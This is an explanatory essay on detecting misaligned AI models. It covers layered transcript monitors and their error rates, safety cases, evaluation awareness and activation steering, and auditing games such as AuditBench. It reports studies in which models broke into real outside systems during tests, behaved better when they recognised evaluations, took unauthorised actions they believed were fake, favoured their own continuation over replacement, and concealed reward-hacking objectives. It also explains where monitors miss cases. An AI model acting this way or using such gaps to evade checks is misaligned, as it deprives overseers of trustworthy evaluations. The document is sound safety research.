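AI reviewers can read far more flagged transcripts than people can. After finding that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and all four were already known. People checking 100 of the flagged transcripts at random would have had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of seeing an incident.

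This moves the need for a very low false-positive rate to the second stage. To leave people with no more than 100 false alarms, an AI reviewer going through 9.2 million flags needs a false-positive rate of about 0.001 percent. Stacking imperfect detectors can achieve a rate that low if their errors are independent. In the example with 10 bad interactions in a million, two detectors that each have a 95 percent catch rate and a 1 percent false-positive rate would together leave about 100 false alarms and 9 true catches, and reviewers with 100 checks would find 8.3 of the bad interactions on average. But the harmless cases that confuse the first detector may well confuse the second. If the second wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless cases the first one flagged, instead of 1 percent, the reviewers are back to finding 0.9.

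It is harder to tell how much such systems miss. Anthropic's large scan found all four known incidents again, but with only four cases, the miss rate could still be as high as 53 percent at 95 percent confidence. In the one miss that Anthropic describes, an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts overlooked the fourth incident because the search for transcripts to scan had missed a set with internet access. Staff found that set in August 2026, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

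OpenAI's evidence has a similar gap. A monitor built on its GPT-5.4 model reviewed tens of millions of trajectories from internal coding agents. According to AI News, it identified every incident that employees had reported, along with others they had not. Employees can report only what they notice, so the monitor's catch rate on everything else could be much lower. Independent figures are scarce. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a secondary summary of that report, gives a monitor catch rate above 80 percent in artificial scenarios, not far below the 95 percent in the example. But reviewers can use the catches only if the false-positive rate is low enough, and the catch rate may not hold for a model trying to avoid notice.

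*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers that OpenAI had by October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first layer is a set of activation probes that OpenAI tunes to catch as much as possible, even though this causes false alarms. An AI reviewer examines what the probes flag, and an investigating agent then looks more closely at anything the reviewer finds suspicious. OpenAI is thus using an unreliable tool for ranking in a production system, where the probes only have to make the reviewer's work manageable. Traffic from the most advanced training runs and from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, goes straight to the AI reviewer.

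OpenAI also sends on a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes let through. If the probes have missed 10 bad cases, the sample has a 40 percent chance of including at least one. If it includes none, OpenAI can be 95 percent confident that the probes missed fewer than about 60, provided that the later layers correctly identify bad cases. Random checks like these may also deter carelessness. The Claude break-ins happened because someone had misconfigured a test that was supposed to have no internet access. An engineer who knows that one in twenty setups is inspected has some reason to check the settings. This deterrence grows roughly with the chance of inspection and doesn't need a minimum level to start working.

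A company that wants to rely on a monitor, though, must show more than a low error rate. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes claims that independent evaluators should test inside AI companies, including that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect a model operating outside its developers' control, and that they can be trusted themselves. Shortfalls in these requirements compound, so a monitor that catches 95 percent of bad cases in the 80 percent of traffic it sees catches 76 percent overall. Anthropic acknowledged in its October 2026 securities filing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour, IBTimes UK reports in *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

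### What a safety case demands

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, describes two kinds for misuse. In one, developers argue that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. In the other, they accept that the model has the ability and use attempts to break its safeguards to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk to an adequate level. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that, while such attempts can currently measure how hard it is to access a dangerous capability, relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

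An alignment evaluation that was the only support for a safety case would need to justify very high confidence. Under the rule from the deploy-or-hold example, if the prior chance of misalignment is 10 percent and deploying a misaligned model would be 10,000 times as bad as deploying an aligned one would be good, a test has to be right 99.91 percent of the time before a pass can justify deployment. Demonstrating that accuracy with the 3/*n* bound would require running the test without a mistake on about 3,300 independently built models whose alignment was already known. Google DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence, so no single evaluation has to be this reliable. The first is to train an aligned model. The second, which includes monitoring and limits on access, is meant to prevent severe harm even if that training fails.

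Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that unknown severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It supports the second claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the particular training the models received, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic judges that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion. If four independent lines each cut the odds of misalignment threefold, a 10 percent chance falls to about 0.14 percent. If all four share one weakness and so amount to a single line, it falls only to 3.6 percent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent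 than it believes.

METR reviewed this argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training counted for less. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. (The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication,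 though it made no redactions.)

So METR accepted the conclusion mostly on the basis of inability, the first of the two grounds in Google DeepMind's plan. That argument doesn't need evidence about what a model is trying to do, so the weak alignment evidence did not change the verdict. Better alignment evidence would also have added little to this decision, since METR already agreed that the risk was low.

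The inability argument gets weaker as models improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time from AI speeding up AI research. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that risk. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer needs evidence about the model's alignment or safeguards to argue that the risk is low. An alignment assessment that made no difference in July could then decide whether the model is released.

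## When reading a model's internals makes behavioural tests worth more

Two pieces of evidence can settle a decision together even if each is useless alone. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2007), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, give the example of an enemy's coded messages. Neither intercepting the messages nor knowing the code is any use without the other, so someone who has one has good reason to want the other.

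Their definition compares four amounts. V₀ is how well a decision turns out on average with no evidence. V₁ and V₂ are how well it turns out with only the first or only the second signal (a signal being any piece of evidence), and V₁₂ is how well it turns out with both. The signals are complements if, in every decision problem,

V₁₂ − V₂ ≥ V₁ − V₀

The left side is the value the first signal adds for someone who already has the second, and the right side is the value it adds for someone with no other evidence. Swapping the signals gives the same condition. If the inequality is reversed in every decision problem, the signals are substitutes.

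The strict definition applies to "every decision problem", which means every prior, every set of actions and every set of payoffs, so few pairs of signals meet it. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and can run two independent tests, each right 65 percent of the time. As before, deploying an aligned model gains 1. If deploying a misaligned one loses 20, either test alone is worth nothing but the two together are worth 0.14, so they are complements for this decision. If it loses 9, either test alone is worth 0.27 and the pair is worth no more, so they are substitutes. Because the result depends on the payoffs, the tests are neither complements nor substitutes under the strict definition. A developer facing one particular decision only needs to know whether the inequality holds for that decision.

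Börgers and colleagues study a simple case with two states of the world and two symmetric signals, each with two possible results. They show that the signals are complements if and only if some result of one signal can count either for or against a hypothesis, depending on the result of the other. In more general cases, a signal that carries no information about the state can also make a second signal more valuable by revealing how good the second signal is. An interpretability tool could do this for a behavioural test by showing whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

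### A test the model may recognise

In the earlier example, the developer has a 10 percent prior and a possible loss of 20. Aligned models always pass the behavioural test, and misaligned models fail it only when they don't recognise it. We now assume that both kinds of model recognise the test 80 percent of the time.

The test alone is still worth nothing, because deploying after a pass gains 0.9 from aligned models and loses 20 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.6 from misaligned ones. A perfect reading of whether the model recognised the test is also worth nothing alone, because aligned and misaligned models recognise it equally often, so the chance of misalignment stays at 10 percent. With both the test and the reading, the developer can deploy only models that pass a test they did not recognise. This excludes every misaligned model and admits one in five aligned models, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

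This pair meets the strict definition. The reading alone adds nothing in any decision problem, so V₂ equals V₀, and the inequality only requires that both signals together be worth at least as much as the test, which is always true because the developer can ignore the reading. The pair would still qualify if misaligned models recognised tests more often than aligned ones, but not if they recognised tests less often, because failing to recognise a test would then be a sign of misalignment and would partly duplicate the test result.

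Even when two methods are complements, the extra value from combining them can be zero in a particular decision. A developer who initially puts the chance of misalignment at 1 percent will deploy unless the model fails the behavioural test. The test is worth 0.04 to this developer, and reading the internals adds nothing, because learning that the model recognised the test would not stop the deployment. In this example, reading the internals helps only a developer who needs reassurance before deploying.

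For the developer with the 10 percent prior, how much the reading adds depends on how often models recognise the test.

| Models recognise the test | Value of the test alone | Value with a perfect reading | Added by the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 45% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

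Reading a model's internals adds most when models recognise the test 45 percent of the time, where the test alone is just short of being useful. It adds nothing if models never recognise the test, because every pass is then trustworthy, or if they always recognise it, because no pass is. A developer whose model recognises almost every test needs a better test more than a better reading of its internals.

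Running more tests has a similar effect if the model recognises each test independently. The reading adds 0.18 with one test and 0.45 with four, but only 0.12 with ten, because a misaligned model would probably fail at least one of ten tests anyway. If a model that recognises one test recognises all of them, the reading adds 0.18 however many tests the developer runs.

Real readings make mistakes. If the reading is right with probability *s*, whether or not the model recognised the test, the test and the reading together are worth

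max(0, 1.06s − 0.88)

The reading therefore has its own reliability threshold of 83 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, the pair is worth 0.07, less than half its value with a perfect reading.

### Lowering recognition instead of reading it

Developers can also try to stop the model from recognising the test. Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs in order to strengthen or suppress a concept, and here the concept is "this is a test". If steering lowers the share of tests that models recognise to *r*, the test alone is worth

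max(0, 0.9 − 2r)

Recognition has to fall below 45 percent before the test has any value. Steering that lowers it from 80 percent to 50 adds no value for this decision, while each percentage point below 45 adds 0.02. Steering would have to bring recognition down to 36 percent to be worth as much as a perfect reading of the original test.

Steering can also damage a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the concept. If this makes one model in ten fail the test at random, whether or not it is aligned, the test loses a tenth of its value to the developer who needs reassurance, and the threshold stays at 45 percent. The developer who starts at 1 percent loses a larger share of the test's value, because a fail no longer proves misalignment. At 20 percent recognition, random failures would cut the test's value to that developer from 0.16 to about 0.07.

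The change in a model's behaviour when researchers suppress recognition is a poor measure of the complementarity, because an aligned model behaves the same whether or not it recognises the test. In the example, lowering recognition from 80 to 20 percent is worth 0.50 even though no aligned model changes its behaviour. The value comes from giving the developer more reason to believe a pass, which now lowers the chance of misalignment from 10 percent to 2.2 percent instead of 8.2 percent. A suppression experiment that finds no change in behaviour can thus be very valuable, but only if recognition really fell. So the experiments below need to measure the changes in both behaviour and recognition, and the change in recognition is much harder to measure.

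### What models say and what they recognise

The easiest way to find out whether a model recognised a test is to look for remarks about testing in its reasoning or answers. Souly, Kirk and colleagues did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In simulated scenarios where a model could sabotage safety research, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5 percent of cases, or 36.3 percent when it reasoned first. For a preview version of the later Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 percent. The later model may have recognised fewer tests, or just as many but mentioned them less often.

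The institute's results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that a model can get better at detecting tests while mentioning them less. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) report in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that when testers asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 detected tests 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous mentions of testing fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6. Asking afterwards may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have while it was working. But a developer who relied on spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the tests were becoming more trustworthy when they may well have been becoming less so, and this is the practical reason for reading the model's internals.

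### Suppressing recognition in Claude models

Anthropic has suppressed evaluation awareness in several Claude models before release. Its tests of Sonnet 4.5 found almost no misalignment, but the model often identified them as tests. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that misbehaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed the related activations. They take this to suggest that the good results came from awareness of the tests, not genuine alignment. That conclusion also depends on the size of the increase. If misbehaviour rose from very rare to slightly less rare, the model could still be well aligned, and the tests could have overstated its alignment only slightly.

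The fullest account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April. Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language, on transcripts from an automated audit in which another AI system plays the user. After researchers removed scenarios that mentioned testing, 7.6 percent of the model's remaining turns showed evaluation awareness, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. The tool found awareness in 0.3 percent of about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside Anthropic. A tool that reported awareness indiscriminately would not produce such a large gap, though Anthropic notes that false readings could be more common in real work with higher stakes.

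Counting turns may understate how often models notice tests. When Anthropic counted whole conversations instead, about 29 percent contained some unspoken awareness. In the example, a perfect reading adds 0.08 if models recognise 7.6 percent of tests and 0.32 if they recognise 29 percent. The right figure depends on whether a model that notices a test in one turn keeps behaving as though it is being tested for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic found no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that provoked the most unspoken awareness and the others. That is mildly reassuring, because a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test should score worse in scenarios where it recognised the test less often, unless those scenarios were also easier.

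To test the effect of awareness directly, Anthropic steered an early version of the model with three vectors (directions in the space of activations). Researchers built each vector by recording the model's activations on pairs of similar prompts and subtracting one set from the other. One vector contrasted an agent that realises it is being tested with one that does not. The other two concerned being monitored and behaving differently when observed. As controls, Anthropic used vectors from pairs unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The researchers steered about as strongly as they could without making the model produce strange or broken text.

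Suppressing any of the three concepts made the model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased most. Obedience to harmful instructions from the operator and deception of users increased less, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, even with steering. The steered model still misbehaved less than two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did without steering.

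So the tests did flatter the model, but apparently not by much. The complementarity might still have been large, since the experiment gave Anthropic a reason to believe the good results. How good a reason depends on how far recognition fell, and Anthropic judged that by how often the model still mentioned testing. Given how little of the model's awareness was spoken to begin with, unspoken recognition could have fallen much less. (The result probably did not decide the release, because Anthropic restricted the model mainly on account of its hacking ability.)

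The increase in cooperation with misuse could also come from reduced wariness. A vector for "this is a test" may carry some general wariness, and a less wary model would help more people with harmful requests even if it had never behaved well just for the test. The train vectors rule out the possibility that any steering would have the same effect, but they don't rule out this explanation. Another experiment in the same assessment shows how steering can mislead. Anthropic found a feature associated with unsafe and risky code, and tested both strengthening and weakening it in a case where the model was searching for login credentials it shouldn't have used. Both changes reduced the searching. With the feature weakened, the model did the task by ordinary means, and with it moderately strengthened, the model refused more often. The rate of misbehaviour alone wouldn't have revealed this difference.

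### When a model fails a test on purpose

The example assumes that recognising a test can only make a model behave better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes cases that don't fit this assumption. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning. It used a tool that translates activations into words to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it said. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model.

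Some of the cases match the example. In a simulated conversation spanning many months, the model supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it, declined to make the user's major decisions and kept suggesting a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, yet at several points the tool described the model as if it were writing an answer to be scored. In other cases, the model believed that its surroundings were fake and that it had been given an opportunity to take an unauthorised action, and it took that action. It also complied with requests that it believed were tests of whether it would refuse. Anthropic did not consider any of these patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

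Cases like these make the reading more useful, because a fail, like a pass, is now ambiguous. Suppose the developer again starts at a 1 percent chance of misalignment, and aligned models that recognise the test fail it 10 percent of the time because they think nothing real is at stake. Aligned models are so much more common that most failures now come from them, so the developer does best to deploy even after a fail, and the test is worthless. With a perfect reading, the developer can hold back only the models that failed without recognising the test, which restores the full value of 0.04. When recognition could only improve behaviour, the reading added nothing for this developer.

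Discounting failures this way is risky because models can be wrong about what is fake. The Claude models that broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests had been told that they were in a simulation. A developer can safely excuse a failure in a test the model recognised only if the model is good at telling tests from real situations. Anthropic now measures how often a model takes seriously harmful actions after deciding that its setting isn't real, and Mythos 5.1 took such actions much less often than Claude Mythos 5.

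### Models built to reveal what they recognise

Nobody knows for certain which tests an ordinary model recognised, so nobody can check a reading of its internals against the truth. One solution is to train a model to behave in a visibly different way when it thinks it is being evaluated. Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda did this in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (2026). As Donnelly and colleagues describe the experiment, the model learned to write Python type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a piece of code expects, during evaluation but not in deployment. It also learned to treat any contact with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. When the researchers steered the model towards deployment, it used fewer type hints. The experiment shows that steering can bring out the behaviour a model has learned to reserve for deployment, which is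 what a developer would need. It is weaker evidence of how well steering would work on a model that had developed such a difference without anyone intending it, or that relied on many subtle cues instead of one that researchers had taught it.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model that comes closer to that case. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that put a section sign in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training stopped the model from discussing evaluation in its reasoning, but it kept using the sign. The model recognises tests from the same sort of cue as the original did, and the sign labels each answer according to whether the model appears to believe it is being tested. However, the sign tends to appear on prompts that the original model had called test questions,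 but not on prompts where the original had suspected someone of probing its intentions, which is the more important suspicion in a test of alignment.

The researchers then tried to remove the sign with a sentence in the system prompt and with activation steering based on a vector from Hua and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign for five of the 14 sets of prompts.

| Prompts | No intervention | Told it is in deployment | Told it is not in an evaluation | Steered towards deployment |
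|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| EvalAwareBench (varied test cues) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the sign everywhere. Steering worked better than telling it that it was in deployment on all 14 sets, but it did little where recognition was strongest, which is where a developer would need it most. The exam questions are not alignment tests, but if an alignment test were as easy to recognise, steering would leave recognition at 91 percent, far above the 45 percent bar, and the test would still be worth nothing. For a test as recognisable as the reasoning problems, steering would lower recognition from 63 percent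 to 38 percent and raise the test's value from 0 to 0.14.

If a sentence in the prompt works better than a steering vector, behavioural tests may not need much help from interpretability, because anyone who can write a prompt can add a sentence. But the sentence may work less well on a misaligned model. Donnelly and colleagues' model trusts its instructions, whereas a model with something to hide has good reason to distrust an assurance that nobody is testing it. Even ordinary models don't fully accept such assurances. When Baek and colleagues told several models that they were in deployment, the models still classed between 15 and 55 percent of interactions as evaluations. Steering has the advantage of not depending on whether the model believes the developer.

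The results for reading were worse. Donnelly and colleagues tested ten probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Each had to predict from activations whether the sign would appear later in the answer. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.66, the best version of the translation method 0.72, and the best version of the question-answering model 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. On one set, all three were close to chance.

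Those figures are too low to help the developer in the example, who could act on a verdict of "not recognised" only if it were at least about 4.9 times as likely when true as when false. If the scores for recognised and unrecognised tests follow two bell curves of equal width, a method with an AUROC of 0.72 can reach that ratio only by giving the verdict very rarely. Even at the best setting, the pair is then worth about 0.003 instead of 0.18. Donnelly and colleagues consider their setup easy in several respects, since the cues are conspicuous and the model reveals its recognition, if only by a sign. Anthropic's tools may be better, but Anthropic has no such labels to check them against, and its probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with its activation verbaliser.

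### Tests that the model seldom recognises

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, found a case where suppressing recognition hardly changed anything. They gave 23 models the same decision twice. In one version the model was the system in use and in the other it was the proposed replacement, with identical performance figures for both. They counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when it played the current system, and replacing it when it played the replacement. Most models did this in more than 40 percent of scenarios. (Choosing at random would give 25 percent.)

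Some models mentioned being tested, so the researchers checked whether awareness of testing was hiding a stronger bias. They used the method of Hua and colleagues to suppress that awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, an open-weight model, and the bias went from 56.7 percent to 56.2. They concluded that awareness was not distorting their results, which is probably right for this model. But the model mentioned testing in only 0.8 percent of its outputs before steering and 0.7 percent afterwards. If it really recognised tests that rarely, there was almost nothing to suppress, and in the example a perfect reading would add only about 0.01. The result is evidence that complementarity was small in this test, but it doesn't show how large it would be in a test that models often recognise.

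Steering the model towards greater awareness did have an effect, raising mentions of testing to 5.2 percent and lowering the bias to 39.9. The extra mentions can't account for the whole fall in bias. Each scenario consists of two answers, so a rise of 4.4 percentage points in answers that mention testing could affect at most about 9 percent of scenarios, yet the bias fell by almost 17 points. Either the steering increased unspoken recognition much more than spoken recognition, or it changed the model's decisions in some other way. If unspoken recognition is the explanation, it may also have been more common before steering than the 0.8 percent rate of mentions.

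In another model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, suppressing awareness reduced the bias from 33.2 percent to 22.4 percent, but strengthening it also reduced the bias, to 27.0 percent. These changes could easily be noise, because the baseline had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. The researchers also wanted to steer Claude Haiku 4.5, which mentioned testing in 9.4 percent of outputs and had a bias of only 12.7 percent, but they had no access to its activations. Outside evaluators often lack such access, and without it they gain nothing from combining tests with steering, however well the two complement each other in principle.

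Other experiments had mixed results on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about being tested, and Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that both the size and the direction of the effect varied between models. A developer would therefore have to measure the effect again for each new model, and couldn't safely assume that an effect that was small in one test would be small in another.

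### Why a model behaves differently when it recognises a test

A model that behaves well only under observation may be scheming, which means deliberately hiding aims its developers would not approve of. Baek and colleagues propose a different explanation: the model is sycophantic and does what it thinks AI researchers want to see. On this view, some of the misbehaviour researchers observe is the model's attempt to please them.

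To compare the explanations, the researchers steered GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, using internal features related to scheming or to sycophancy. The model read passages that imitated either AI researchers or ordinary users, and was told to add type hints to its code if it suspected an evaluation. Strengthening the sycophancy features improved its ability to tell the two kinds of passage apart about as much as strengthening the scheming features did. In a separate experiment, training models to be more sycophantic also tended to improve this ability, with little increase in misalignment. The researchers found that current methods can't separate scheming from sycophancy in these tests, but they don't claim to have ruled out scheming.

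This fits the assumption that knowing whether a model recognises a test is worth nothing alone, because schemers and flatterers both recognise tests. Steering to suppress that recognition should therefore make a schemer look worse and a model that misbehaves to interest researchers look better. It made Mythos Preview misbehave more overall, so performing for researchers can't have been the main influence there. But a developer who saw no change might be looking at two effects that cancel out, and would need to read the model's motives as well as its recognition to find out. Benchmarks that test auditing tools directly can measure how well interpretability tools uncover hidden motives.

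### More realistic tests

Making a test more realistic makes a model less likely to recognise it as a test, and doing so requires no access to the model's internals. Souly and colleagues adapted Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model simulates the user and the computer environment for another. They copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make the simulation look like ordinary use. On everyday coding tasks, the best of the models they tested could tell the simulated transcripts from real ones only 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In scenarios with an opportunity for sabotage, Sonnet 4.5 judged the adapted version less test-like than the original 74 percent of the time.

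But the models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use. Souly and colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable, because the tasks themselves are unusual. Few models have yet had a real chance to sabotage safety research, so the appearance of one is a clue that the model is being tested. Realistic surroundings don't remove that clue, so a developer may also need to use steering.

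Realism and steering can be complements or substitutes in the example, depending on the starting rate of recognition. Suppose each cuts recognition by a third. Starting from 80 percent, they are complements, because either one alone leaves recognition at 53 percent and the test worth nothing, while both together lower it to 36 percent and make the test worth 0.19. Starting from 40 percent, where the test already has some value, they are substitutes, because the first one the developer adds raises that value by 0.27 and the second by only 0.18.

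## How behavioural experiments show which interpretability tools help

Interpreting a model's internals can make a behavioural test more useful, but only if the interpretation is accurate. If a tool translates an activation as "this looks like a test", researchers have no reference translation to check it against. They can, however, predict how the model should behave if the translation is right, and test whether it does. So behavioural tests also make interpretability tools more useful, as they must if the two are complements.

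Checking is most clearly needed for natural-language autoencoders, which include the activation verbaliser Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open-weight models. Another language model, shown only the description, could pick the true continuation of the original text from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. Yet more than three quarters of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. For a sentence that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one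 description gave three other names.

A model can represent things the text never mentions, so a claim about the model may be true even if the text doesn't support it. Auditors most want claims of this kind, but they can't use the text to confirm them. They also can't rely on how convincing a description sounds. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 40 in 95 percent of cases, but true descriptions beat fluent rivals containing a few false claims in only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons, where chance is 50 percent.

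### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. Because the first group knows the answer, it can score the investigators. It can also measure how much each tool helps by varying the tools they are given.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed such games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, which means seeking high scores in training rather than the results those scores should measure, and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that then investigated the model found the objective. Because people vary in skill, four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference. Adding more is hard because nobody can play the same game again once they know the answer.

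AI agents can play it as often as researchers like. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that solved the same game in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when another layer of the system combined the findings of many agents. Single agents tended to fixate on their early ideas. At 13 percent per attempt, four independent attempts would already have a 43 percent chance of including a right answer, so part of the difficulty may be recognising it among the wrong ones. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. In one run, an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to it. (Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the scores may flatter it.)

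### AuditBench

A test with only one hidden objective may happen to favour one tool. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models in *AuditBench*, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising the work of Anthropic researchers but nobody else's. Two of the four models learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from synthetic documents describing it. Within each pair, one model received milder training against confessing, and the other received stronger training that also penalised confessions directly.

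The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has an additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it names ten candidate behaviours, and it succeeds if an AI judge finds the hidden behaviour among them. Each configuration's score is an average over 896 runs, 16 per target model.

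| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Chat plus a plain sampling tool | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The sampling tools get text from a model in unusual ways. With prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue raw text without the chat format. None of these tools helped when the agent had to think up its own inputs. Scores rose by roughly 17 to 23 percentage points when Sheshadri and colleagues added scaffolding, in which a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them all and returned the results.

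This suggests that text completion and scaffolding are complements, but proving it would require measuring how well scaffolding does with ordinary chat. Text completion added nothing without scaffolding, and the two together reached 58.0 percent success. If a hundred generated chat questions would raise success to 45 percent, text completion adds 13 points with scaffolding and none without. If they would raise it to 59 percent, text completion adds nothing even with scaffolding, and the whole gain comes from scaffolding.

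The pattern of successes makes the second possibility unlikely. Scaffolded text completion prompts models to write document-like text, and it did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, reaching 86.6 percent on those with the milder training. Scaffolded user sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to try next. A long list of ordinary questions might never have mentioned Anthropic.

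An improvement of this size could change a decision. The developer with a 10 percent prior needed a test that catches more than 55 percent of misaligned models before a pass could justify deployment. An audit that catches 35.5 percent is worth nothing to that developer, and one that catches 58 percent is worth 0.06. These values assume that the audit never flags a benign model. AuditBench can't test that assumption, because every one of its models has something to find and the agent gets ten guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) does include benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. With only two benign models, the false-positive rate could be as high as 78 percent at 95 percent confidence, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

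### Tools that read or change activations

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five white-box tools, which need access to a model's activations. Two were forms of activation steering. The other three were sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into labelled features; the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into word predictions; and activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations.

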